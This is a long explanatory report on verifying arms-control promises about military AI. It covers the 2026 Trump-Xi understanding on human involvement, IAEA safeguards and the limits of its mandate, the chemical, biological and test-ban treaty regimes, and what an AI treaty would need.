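Donald Trump and Xi discussed a wider range of decisions in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The military part of their understanding is known mainly from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who described it on television the next day. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported. No written statement issued after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

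In the Chinese account, reported by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The fuller summary in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds that they should communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks. Neither article quotes a Chinese promise about military operations. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's version, but they describe what he thought the countries should do, not something they had agreed.

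Russia has also made a promise, stating in a paper that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment" over nuclear weapons. strategicsimplicity, who quotes the paper in *Messages from Moscow*, knows of no earlier Russian statement of this kind.

| Statement | What humans keep | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, echoed in a Chinese summary |
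| France, UK and US, 2025 | Control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Joint written statement |
| Russia | "Decisive" involvement and judgement over nuclear weapons | Government paper |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Involvement in major military operations | Bessent's spoken account |

The 2026 understanding covers more operations than the 2024 one because it includes conventional attacks, but it seems to require less of the humans, since a person can be "involved" without controlling anything, for example by reading out a machine's order. A nuclear launch is presumably a major operation, though Bessent's quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the two governments have not said which other operations count as major or how anyone would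 monitor compliance.

The understanding still has some value. Either leader would now be embarrassed to announce an automatic launch system, and officials can cite the leaders' words when they ask for more detailed talks. But the understanding does not replace the 2024 statement, which both governments put in writing and worded more clearly.

### Why nobody inspects command systems

No existing body has a mandate to inspect nuclear command systems. The IAEA tracks nuclear material, but its powers do not extend to the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states. The test-ban organisation's sensors detect explosions. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for inspections of missiles and warheads, but it expired in February 2026.

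The Assembly has created a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, who will meet from January 2027 to September 2029. The topics suggested for them include warheads, nuclear material, facilities and delivery vehicles, but not command systems. The experts will approve their own programme and could perhaps add command systems. They would then be studying how to verify that states keep AI out of launch decisions, which no treaty requires. The United States voted against creating the group because of its cost.

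A new inspectorate would face a secrecy problem. An inspector who learned which signals the warning software ignores would learn how to hide a real launch from it or fake one. Details of how orders reach submarines could help an enemy block those orders. Governments already let inspectors count some missiles, because knowing how many a rival has does not make them much easier to disable, whereas knowing how the command system works could.

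Software is also easy to change, so a state could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program and compare it later, but they would have to trust the computer that reported the fingerprint. Every legitimate security update would also change the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to examine each new version or accept the state's word about it.

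Even with perfect access to the software, inspectors could not tell how much people rely on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. A log can show that an officer confirmed an alarm after 40 seconds, but not whether she weighed the evidence or just trusted the screen. Two crews with identical software, orders and logs could differ greatly in how much control they have.

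States have less reason to break a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions than to break promises about most other weapons. A government that lets software launch its missiles risks starting a nuclear war by mistake, and its own people would be among the victims. Without verification, this promise is therefore more believable than a promise not to build strike drones. It is least believable from a state that expects an attack on its leaders, because automatic retaliation might look safer to that state than no retaliation.

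### What could still help

Nuclear-armed states could make their declarations more specific without revealing much. They could promise that no single program will process data from both kinds of warning sensor, that officers can always see the data behind an AI assessment, and that nobody will propose a launch on an AI warning alone. France, the UK and the US have already accepted the principle, since their declarations cover the actions that inform a decision. They would need to say which actions they consider critical, because a government could otherwise decide that filtering satellite data is not one of them.

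In talks about doctrine, states could then test what the declarations mean by asking, for example, how each would react if its AI warning system failed during a crisis. If a state would treat the failure as the start of an attack, its rivals should know this before their intelligence services break into the system to spy on it. The state could answer without revealing much about its software.

The difficulty is getting all five nuclear-weapon states to talk. The United States has proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, but China's disarmament chief said in April 2026 that his country had "no interest" in them. The final NPT draft would have scheduled discussions of each state's national report, and an earlier version would have had the UN's disarmament office collect questions in advance. The five could still answer questions voluntarily, but they seem unlikely to do so in public.

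Agreeing on failure tests would be more demanding. States could draw up a common list of faults, such as reflected sunlight, a missing radar feed or data that a hacker has altered. Each would test its own systems against the list and tell the others that it had done so, without sharing its software or detailed results. They could also agree in advance to withdraw any system that fails until engineers have fixed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war, so even compiling the list would be useful.

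The tests should include people. In an exercise, trainers could mix false alarms with realistic ones and count how many of the false ones the officers reject. This would measure automation bias across a crew, which an inspector could not do by examining the software, though it would not reveal what any one officer was thinking. Other states would have to trust the reported results, but each government would have a strong reason of its own to learn how its crews perform.

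Exercises would have to stay off the live warning network. In November 1979, a training scenario ran on operational computers at the US air defence headquarters and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert.

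## What can the IAEA do, and does its mandate reach AI?

The IAEA checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It has no authority over AI as such, and can deal with AI only where software helps run a nuclear plant, threatens one, or forms part of nuclear research that a state must declare.

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) names Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. The agency is good at measuring what states show it but has been less successful at finding what they hide, and it depends on others to punish violators.

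### Promotion and control in one Statute

Article II of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty of 1956, requires the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Its staff therefore advise governments on reactors and cancer treatment while its inspectors check the same governments' uranium. Critics see a conflict of interest, though the agency has reported states it was helping, including Iran. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors partly because they were also promised access to the technology.

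Safeguards are the agency's system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections for detecting diversion of nuclear material. The Statute lets the agency apply them to its own projects or when states request them, so the Statute does not by itself oblige a country to admit inspectors to its national programme. That obligation comes mainly from the NPT, under which every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement. Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but only as far as the particular arrangement requires. The standard agreements narrow this access further, limiting routine inspections to certain points in declared plants.

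A Board of Governors from 35 member states supervises this work. The outgoing Board chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading country of any region those ten leave out. All the agency's members elect the other 22. Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions, so neither Russia nor China can block a finding alone, as either can in the Security Council. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, runs the staff under the Board's control.

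### One inspection cycle

A country that builds a plant to make reactor fuel must send the IAEA the design, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches it. Under the current rule, the country must send the design as soon as it decides to build. The older rule normally required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a country could spend years building a plant without telling the agency.

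Once the plant is running, the operator keeps accounts and the state sends them to Vienna. They include an itemised list of the material's type, quantity, location and form, as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains. The agency then works out the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,100 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator can find only 597 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or a scale may be inaccurate.

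Inspectors check the accounts against the material in the plant. They count the containers, weigh some of them, and put seals on those that should stay closed. A seal reveals tampering, though it doesn't prevent it. An inspector who finds a seal intact three months later doesn't need to measure the contents again. Cameras record the places where material could leave the plant.

Inspectors also send small samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A few particles on a cloth can show that someone has enriched uranium further than the state declared.

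Analysts then compare what the state reported with what inspectors found and with other sources, such as scientific papers, trade data and satellite images. They reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. According to Krawec, the system works because of this cross-checking, since a false declaration has to be consistent with everything else the agency knows to go undetected.

If inspectors find a breach, Article XII.C requires them to tell the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports any non-compliance it finds to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's help, and member states can suspend a persistent offender's rights, but these penalties matter little to a government determined to build a bomb.

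The IAEA's inspections are a large routine operation. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities and other locations. They had drawn conclusions for 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

### How much missing material matters

The agency's basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, but some critics think they are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency also aims to detect a diversion before the state could finish a weapon, which means within about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that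 is nearly ready for use.

Both goals are realistic at an ordinary power reactor, where inspectors can count fuel assemblies. They are much harder to meet at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, because the material flows through tanks and pipes. A large plant can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error leaves an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

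Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg. If the agency raised an alarm whenever more than 132 kg seemed to be missing, an honest operator would trigger one about one year in 20. If the operator secretly removed 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. The chance would reach 95% only if the operator removed about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the agency's measure.

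Monthly accounts would help detect a sudden theft, because a 1% error on a month's plutonium is under 7 kg, but they would help much less against someone who took less than a kilogram a month. At such plants the agency must therefore rely heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are present whenever the plant operates. More accurate accounting would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### What each agreement covers

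| Agreement | States | What inspectors can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards | NPT parties without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Weak tools for finding undeclared sites |
| Additional Protocol, on top of an existing agreement | About 140 | Also mines, workshops for centrifuge parts and some research, often at 24 hours' notice | Voluntary |
| Voluntary offer | China, France, Russia, UK, US | Civilian plants the government offers | Arsenals and everything not offered |
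| Agreements on specific items | India, Israel, Pakistan | Particular plants and supplies | Everything else |

Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors mostly check whether a state's declaration is correct, and the Additional Protocol helps them judge whether it is also complete. For example, a state that wanted a secret enrichment plant would need a centrifuge workshop, but the workshop contains no uranium, so it does not appear in the ordinary accounts of nuclear material.

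IAEA safeguards do not cover the arsenals of nuclear-armed states, for political reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the NPT and required safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. From 1996 to 2002 the agency worked with the United States and Russia on ways to verify surplus weapons material without revealing bomb designs, but the two governments never put the results into practice. As a result, the three main competitors in military AI are among the countries where the agency's inspectors have the fewest rights.

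### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Before 1991, Iraq appeared to be keeping its non-proliferation commitments. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency the right to search the whole country, and inspectors uncovered the programme within months. The Council condemned the breach, kept up sanctions and had the agency dismantle the programme. The earlier failure to detect it led to the Additional Protocol, which the agency's Board approved in 1997.

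Iraq also shows that a favourable finding may not protect a state. In March 2003 the agency told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme after three months of inspections. The United States and its allies invaded later that month.

The agency had more success in detecting North Korea's cheating. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples from the site showed that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs then revealed two suspected waste stores, which North Korea refused to let inspectors enter. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council asked it to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in 2006, tested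 a bomb. The Council imposed sanctions only after that test.

Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007, before the agency knew of the site. The United States said the following year that the building had been a secret reactor. Inspectors visited once in 2008 and found processed uranium particles, but Syria refused further access. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Council over Russian and Chinese opposition, but the Council took no action.

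### Iran up to November 2026

Outsiders also exposed Iran's programme. An exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors then documented years of undeclared work. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Russia and China voted for sanctions, and the pressure contributed to a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted more inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the agency could no longer monitor its centrifuge workshops.

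On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November.

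The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of 4 June, gives the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% just before the attacks. At 60%, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it further for a typical weapon. Inspectors had verified almost all of it before the war. The agency now relies partly on commercial satellite images. Early in 2026 these showed vehicles regularly moving near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency also does not know the exact location of one declared enrichment plant.

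A second war began on 28 February 2026. In a report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, though he did not say that it had, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A government deciding how to respond to a rival therefore has to plan for the possibility that inspectors cannot tell whether the rival is complying or cheating. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had got into only the Bushehr power plant. Grossi suggested that Iran let them back gradually.

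The IAEA's Board was slow to refer Iran's case. Under Article XII.C the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but the article sets no deadline. In June 2026 the Board was still discussing "the timing and content" of the report. On 9 September, 15 months after its finding, it voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

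Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". Events over the next few weeks supported his view. Massoud's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that on 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although the draft received 11 votes in favour. In October Russia and China voted against discussing Iran, but the majority kept it on the agenda and the Council heard Grossi. The Council had adopted no new measures against Iran by the end of November.

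The sanctions had returned a year earlier, in 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used an unusual procedure in the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. A party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could only block that vote, so it could not stop the sanctions from returning. Negotiators could write a similar procedure into an agreement on AI, but they could not make other states apply the penalty, just as Russia and China refused to recognise the returned sanctions on Iran.

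The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". This may be true of some buildings, but it does not explain why inspectors cannot visit most of the undamaged ones. Iran has also accused its attackers of using the agency's legal authority as cover. The attack's timing, after the Board's vote in June 2025, is weak evidence for this, since Israel must have planned the attack long before the vote. But Iran's fear that openness could help an enemy choose targets is reasonable. The United States added to this fear by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi had to assure Iran that his staff would protect confidential information.

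The agency's own samples exposed the cheating only in North Korea. In the other cases, a war, foreign intelligence or an opposition group led to the discovery, and inspectors then confirmed and documented much of what had happened. The Security Council imposed heavy penalties on Iraq and Iran when its permanent members agreed, but it did nothing about Syria, where they were divided.

### Where the mandate meets AI

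The agency's functions under Article III of its Statute concern atomic energy. It safeguards uranium, plutonium and thorium, not chips or model weights. Its work therefore covers AI only where AI is connected with nuclear activities.

The IAEA's mandate reaches AI most directly through nuclear safety. If an operator wants an AI system to control a reactor's cooling pumps, the agency can publish standards for testing the software and send experts if the government asks. The national regulator still decides whether to allow the system. The agency can also advise on protecting a plant's computers from an attacker who uses AI, though it has no right to examine the attacker's model. If an attack causes an accident, the agency's emergency centre can help states share information.

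The Additional Protocol also connects the IAEA's mandate to AI, though less obviously. It requires states to declare certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the research uses no nuclear material. If a government paid for an AI system designed specifically to make centrifuges more efficient, it would probably have to declare the project, but it would not have to declare a general-purpose chatbot that the same engineers used.

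At a nuclear power station with a data centre next door, IAEA inspectors can count the fuel in the reactor. The Additional Protocol might also let them look in the data centre if they suspected that someone was hiding uranium there. But their mandate would not let them ask what the chips were running, even if it was an air force's targeting system.

The agency's public statements on AI have mostly been about the use of AI in nuclear science and the electricity AI needs. It published a report on AI in nuclear applications in 2022 and held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025. Grossi has argued that nuclear power suits data centres because it is steady and low in carbon. This work is part of the agency's role in promoting nuclear technology and gives it no authority over what the data centres do.

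### Could the agency take on more?

Two provisions of the IAEA Statute could be stretched to cover AI. Article III lets the agency apply safeguards, at the parties' request, to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement". Read on its own, this could include an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Article XX lets the Board add "such other material" to the list of source materials, which might seem to let it add chips.

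Neither reading is convincing. Article II confines the agency's objectives to atomic energy, and the other source materials in Article XX are all forms of uranium or thorium. A state that disagreed with the Board could take the question to the International Court of Justice. Even if the Board won, no country would have to open its data centres unless it had agreed to.

The 2015 deal with Iran is the closest precedent for asking the agency to check software. Iran promised not to develop or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosions, but the deal did not say what Iran had to declare or which places inspectors could visit to check this. Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, said in 2017 that the agency's tools were limited here, and Russia denied that the agency had any authority to verify the promise. Because of these gaps in the deal, the agency struggled even though the subject was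 clearly nuclear.

Members could amend the Statute to include AI. Two thirds of those voting in the General Conference would have to approve the change, and two thirds of all members would then have to accept it under their own constitutions. The amendment would then bind every member, including those that opposed it, though they could leave the agency. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but too few members have accepted it for it to take effect. An amendment giving the agency power over AI, the most valuable technology of its richest members, would be far more controversial.

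Amending the Statute would allow the IAEA to inspect AI, but states would still need a treaty or separate agreements that obliged them to let inspectors in. A treaty could assign the inspections to the IAEA if members had amended the Statute, or it could create its own inspectorate, which would not require an amendment.

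## What do the chemical, biological and nuclear-test treaties show?

Negotiators of a treaty on military AI would face problems that have already arisen with treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, and its members can punish a violator by majority vote, but the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. The nuclear test ban has never taken effect, although a worldwide network already monitors for tests.

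### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, uses a general-purpose criterion. This bans a dual-use item based on its intended purpose instead of a fixed list. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The negotiators could not rely on a list of known weapons, because chemists can invent new ones. They also could not ban dual-use chemicals such as chlorine outright, because chlorine makes water safe to drink, although Syrian forces have also dropped it on civilians in barrel bombs.

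The Convention lists chemicals in schedules, which mainly determine what states must declare and let inspectors check. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 was not on any schedule, but it was still illegal because nobody could claim a peaceful purpose for it.

States could apply the same criterion to an AI model that uses satellite images, road reports and the last known positions of armed groups. An aid agency might use the model to route convoys away from those groups, while an army might use it to rank them as targets. A ban on the model would take it away from the aid agency, but an exemption for humanitarian software would let the army keep it. The general-purpose criterion avoids this choice by judging each user's purpose.

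But the criterion works only if some purpose is forbidden. An army has no lawful reason to fill a shell with chlorine, whereas selecting targets is a normal part of war. States would first have to agree on which uses of AI to forbid, such as letting software choose people to attack without a person approving each target.

Inspectors would then have to establish the purpose. With chemicals, they can use quantity as evidence, since a waterworks with 50 times the chlorine it needs may have another use for it. Quantity would not help with software, because one copy can plan ten routes or rank 10,000 targets. Inspectors would instead have to check what the model is connected to. A model that receives lorry positions and sends directions to drivers is probably routing aid deliveries, while one that receives drone video and sends coordinates to an artillery unit is selecting targets. As with nuclear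 command software, an engineer could change the connections after the inspectors left. The criterion is a good way to write a rule on AI because nobody has to keep a list of models up to date, but compliance would be much harder to verify than it is for chemicals.

### Why companies let inspectors in

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks and dyes, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. A plant that makes more than a tonne of it a year must report this to its government, which informs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Above ten tonnes, the OPCW can send inspectors at 48 hours' notice. They compare the plant's records with its equipment and stocks, and check that it is not making anything undeclared.

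The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. From April 1997 to June 2014, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds in over 80 countries and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared.

Chemical companies accepted inspections partly because they had helped design them. The main American trade association advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to ratify it. Its members wanted to distance their business from poison gas. They also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. Plants can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or withholding some documents, as long as they show in another way that they are complying.

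AI developers have less reason to accept inspectors than chemical companies did. Chemical weapons were not an important market for those companies, whereas armed forces buy AI. But Anthropic's head has asked the Security Council for better verification, so some AI companies might accept inspectors. A treaty could give the others a commercial reason to do so, for instance by restricting sales of AI chips to countries that don't join.

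### The inspection nobody requests

Routine inspections cover only what a state declares. If a member suspects a hidden weapons site, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, although the OPCW completed a trial run in the United States in 2001. In the Convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of cheating but never asked for an inspection. One likely reason is that a request can reveal how the accuser got its information. Also, if inspectors find nothing, the accused state looks innocent and may demand an inspection in return.

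*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, before it bombed Syria over a chemical attack on the town of Douma. The argument is fairly convincing for one target, the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had found nothing suspicious a few months earlier. But the coalition wanted to punish the attack quickly, and a challenge inspection is only a way to look for violations.

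The procedure would also be too slow for inspecting software. The accused government can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. It would struggle to remove every trace of nerve agent from a factory in that time, but it could easily replace a targeting program.

### Syria and the dispute over blame

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under pressure after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. According to AP (2026), Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more. The OPCW supervised the destruction of the declared stockpile, yet chemical attacks continued.

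At first the OPCW's fact-finding team could say whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify the attackers. The joint team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself assign blame. Russia objected that only the Security Council could do this.

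In 2020 the new investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Syria and Russia denied the accusation and criticised the investigators' methods, because the investigators had not been able to visit the sites and could not personally vouch for how every sample had reached them. Two former OPCW inspectors publicly disputed the organisation's findings on Douma. The director-general rejected their criticism, and in 2023 the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack too.

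In April 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Russia, China and Iran voted against but could not block the decision, because it needed only two thirds of the votes cast. The penalty probably mattered little to President Bashar al-Assad, who was fighting a civil war.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors search undeclared sites. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). The find shows that Syria's declaration was false and makes the Assad government's denials much harder to believe, though it does not prove who carried out each attack.

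The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus in July 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. The search may never be complete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026) that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration. Majority voting let the OPCW accuse and punish Syria, but inspectors found the weapons hidden by the Assad government only after it fell.

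### Why biology has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose, but it created no organisation to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol on verification in the 1990s. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put trade secrets and its research on biological defence at risk. The United States was too pessimistic about what inspectors can find. UN inspectors in Iraq learned that the country had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria. Its hospitals could not have used nearly that much. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons.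 But the protocol would not have given inspectors the exceptional powers they had in Iraq after the Gulf War.

Many of the reasons for thinking biology unverifiable also apply to software.

| Reason | Does it hold for software? |
|---|---|
| The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons | Yes. The same model can work for a hospital or an army. |
| A tiny sample can grow into a large stock | Yes. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. |
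| A laboratory can remove evidence before inspectors arrive | Mostly. Deleting a program is easy, but logs and backups may survive elsewhere. |
| Inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets | Yes. Someone who steals the weights has most of the product. |
| A weapons programme can fit in a small, ordinary building | Only partly. Small computers can run targeting software, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre. |
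| Dangerous germs also occur in nature | No. Someone must have built or installed a targeting program. |

Because germs occur naturally, a government that violates a ban on biological weapons can blame an outbreak on natural causes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and for more than a decade the government blamed contaminated meat. A government whose army had a banned AI targeting program could not use this excuse, though it could claim that the program was only for training exercises.

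Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates the group's progress, because states can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. Delegates still disagreed about the role of consensus and whether verification measures could be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding".

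The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would be modest, since the draft provides for scientific advice, international cooperation and more talks on verification, but no inspectorate.

### Monitoring a ban that is not in force

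The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China. The states that signed the treaty set up a preparatory body, the CTBTO, which began building the monitoring network without waiting for the missing ratifications. About 90% of the 337 planned facilities are in place, according to NORSAR's *About the Treaty*.

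Some stations detect shock waves in the ground and sound in the oceans and air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. When North Korea tested a bomb on 25 May 2009, seismic stations registered it at 00:54 GMT. The CTBTO sent governments its first estimate of the location, time and magnitude at 02:24, as its *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test* shows. The network has detected all six North Korean tests.

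The nuclear-test-ban treaty's monitoring network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Below that level, the evidence may be inconclusive. The United States has accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network recorded two very small seismic events in western China that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for the network to identify them as a nuclear test, according to CTBTO (2026). Inspectors can look for more evidence on the ground only once the treaty is in force, and 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection.

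Floyd (2026), the CTBTO's head, points out that states carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. The treaty does not explain the whole decline, because the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing by 1992. But the treaty's monitoring network makes it harder to resume testing in secret, and it can also clear a state of suspicion. Rudaw reports that the CTBTO rejected social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in 2024 were nuclear tests.

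Governments could likewise start monitoring AI before they agree on limits. But other countries can detect an underground nuclear test without the tester's permission because its shock waves cross borders, whereas targeting software on an army's server gives off no comparable signal. Large training runs may be easier to detect than such software because they need many chips and a lot of power.

### What the three bodies do about AI

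The OPCW has done the most on AI. It appointed 15 experts from 14 countries to study the technology during 2025, and they published their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings in Shanghai. The United States and China, the main rivals in AI, can evidently cooperate when the subject is a weapon both have renounced.

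The experts found that AI already helps chemists plan how to make a substance, and that it could reduce the time and skill needed to design a toxic one. AI might find a way to make a nerve agent from ingredients that aren't listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and routine inspections could easily miss production using those ingredients. Automated laboratories that take orders remotely could also remove some of the usual signs of a weapons programme. The Convention already prohibits using AI to develop a chemical weapon because it bans development by any method, but inspectors would have less evidence to help them detect violations.

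The report makes 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW draw up a list of signs of misuse for governments to watch for, such as unusual queries on software that plans chemical synthesis. The OPCW should also list the companies that sell such software and warn them about the risks, though the experts did not propose inspecting the companies. It should also use AI to read members' declarations, with staff reviewing every record.

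The biological convention has no comparable body. The working group's chair, Frederico Meyer, told delegates in August 2026 that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. The proposed science mechanism could study this, and IAP (2024), a network of science academies, has held a trial meeting on AI with 38 experts. For several years, CTBTO analysts have used a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to help pick out events in data from its monitoring network.

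### What an AI treaty would need

An AI treaty would have to forbid an activity that inspectors can detect, preferably from outside the country. This favours limits on training large models over limits on targeting software. The chemical treaty shows that inspectors can work with a weaker signal if they have access, but they may find little when a government is determined to hide something, as in Syria.

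Companies would also have to accept inspections. Their acceptance matters more for AI than it did for nuclear tests, which governments carried out themselves. If developers oppose inspections because they could expose trade secrets, governments that want to avoid limits can use the same argument, as the United States did in 2001 against inspections for biological weapons.

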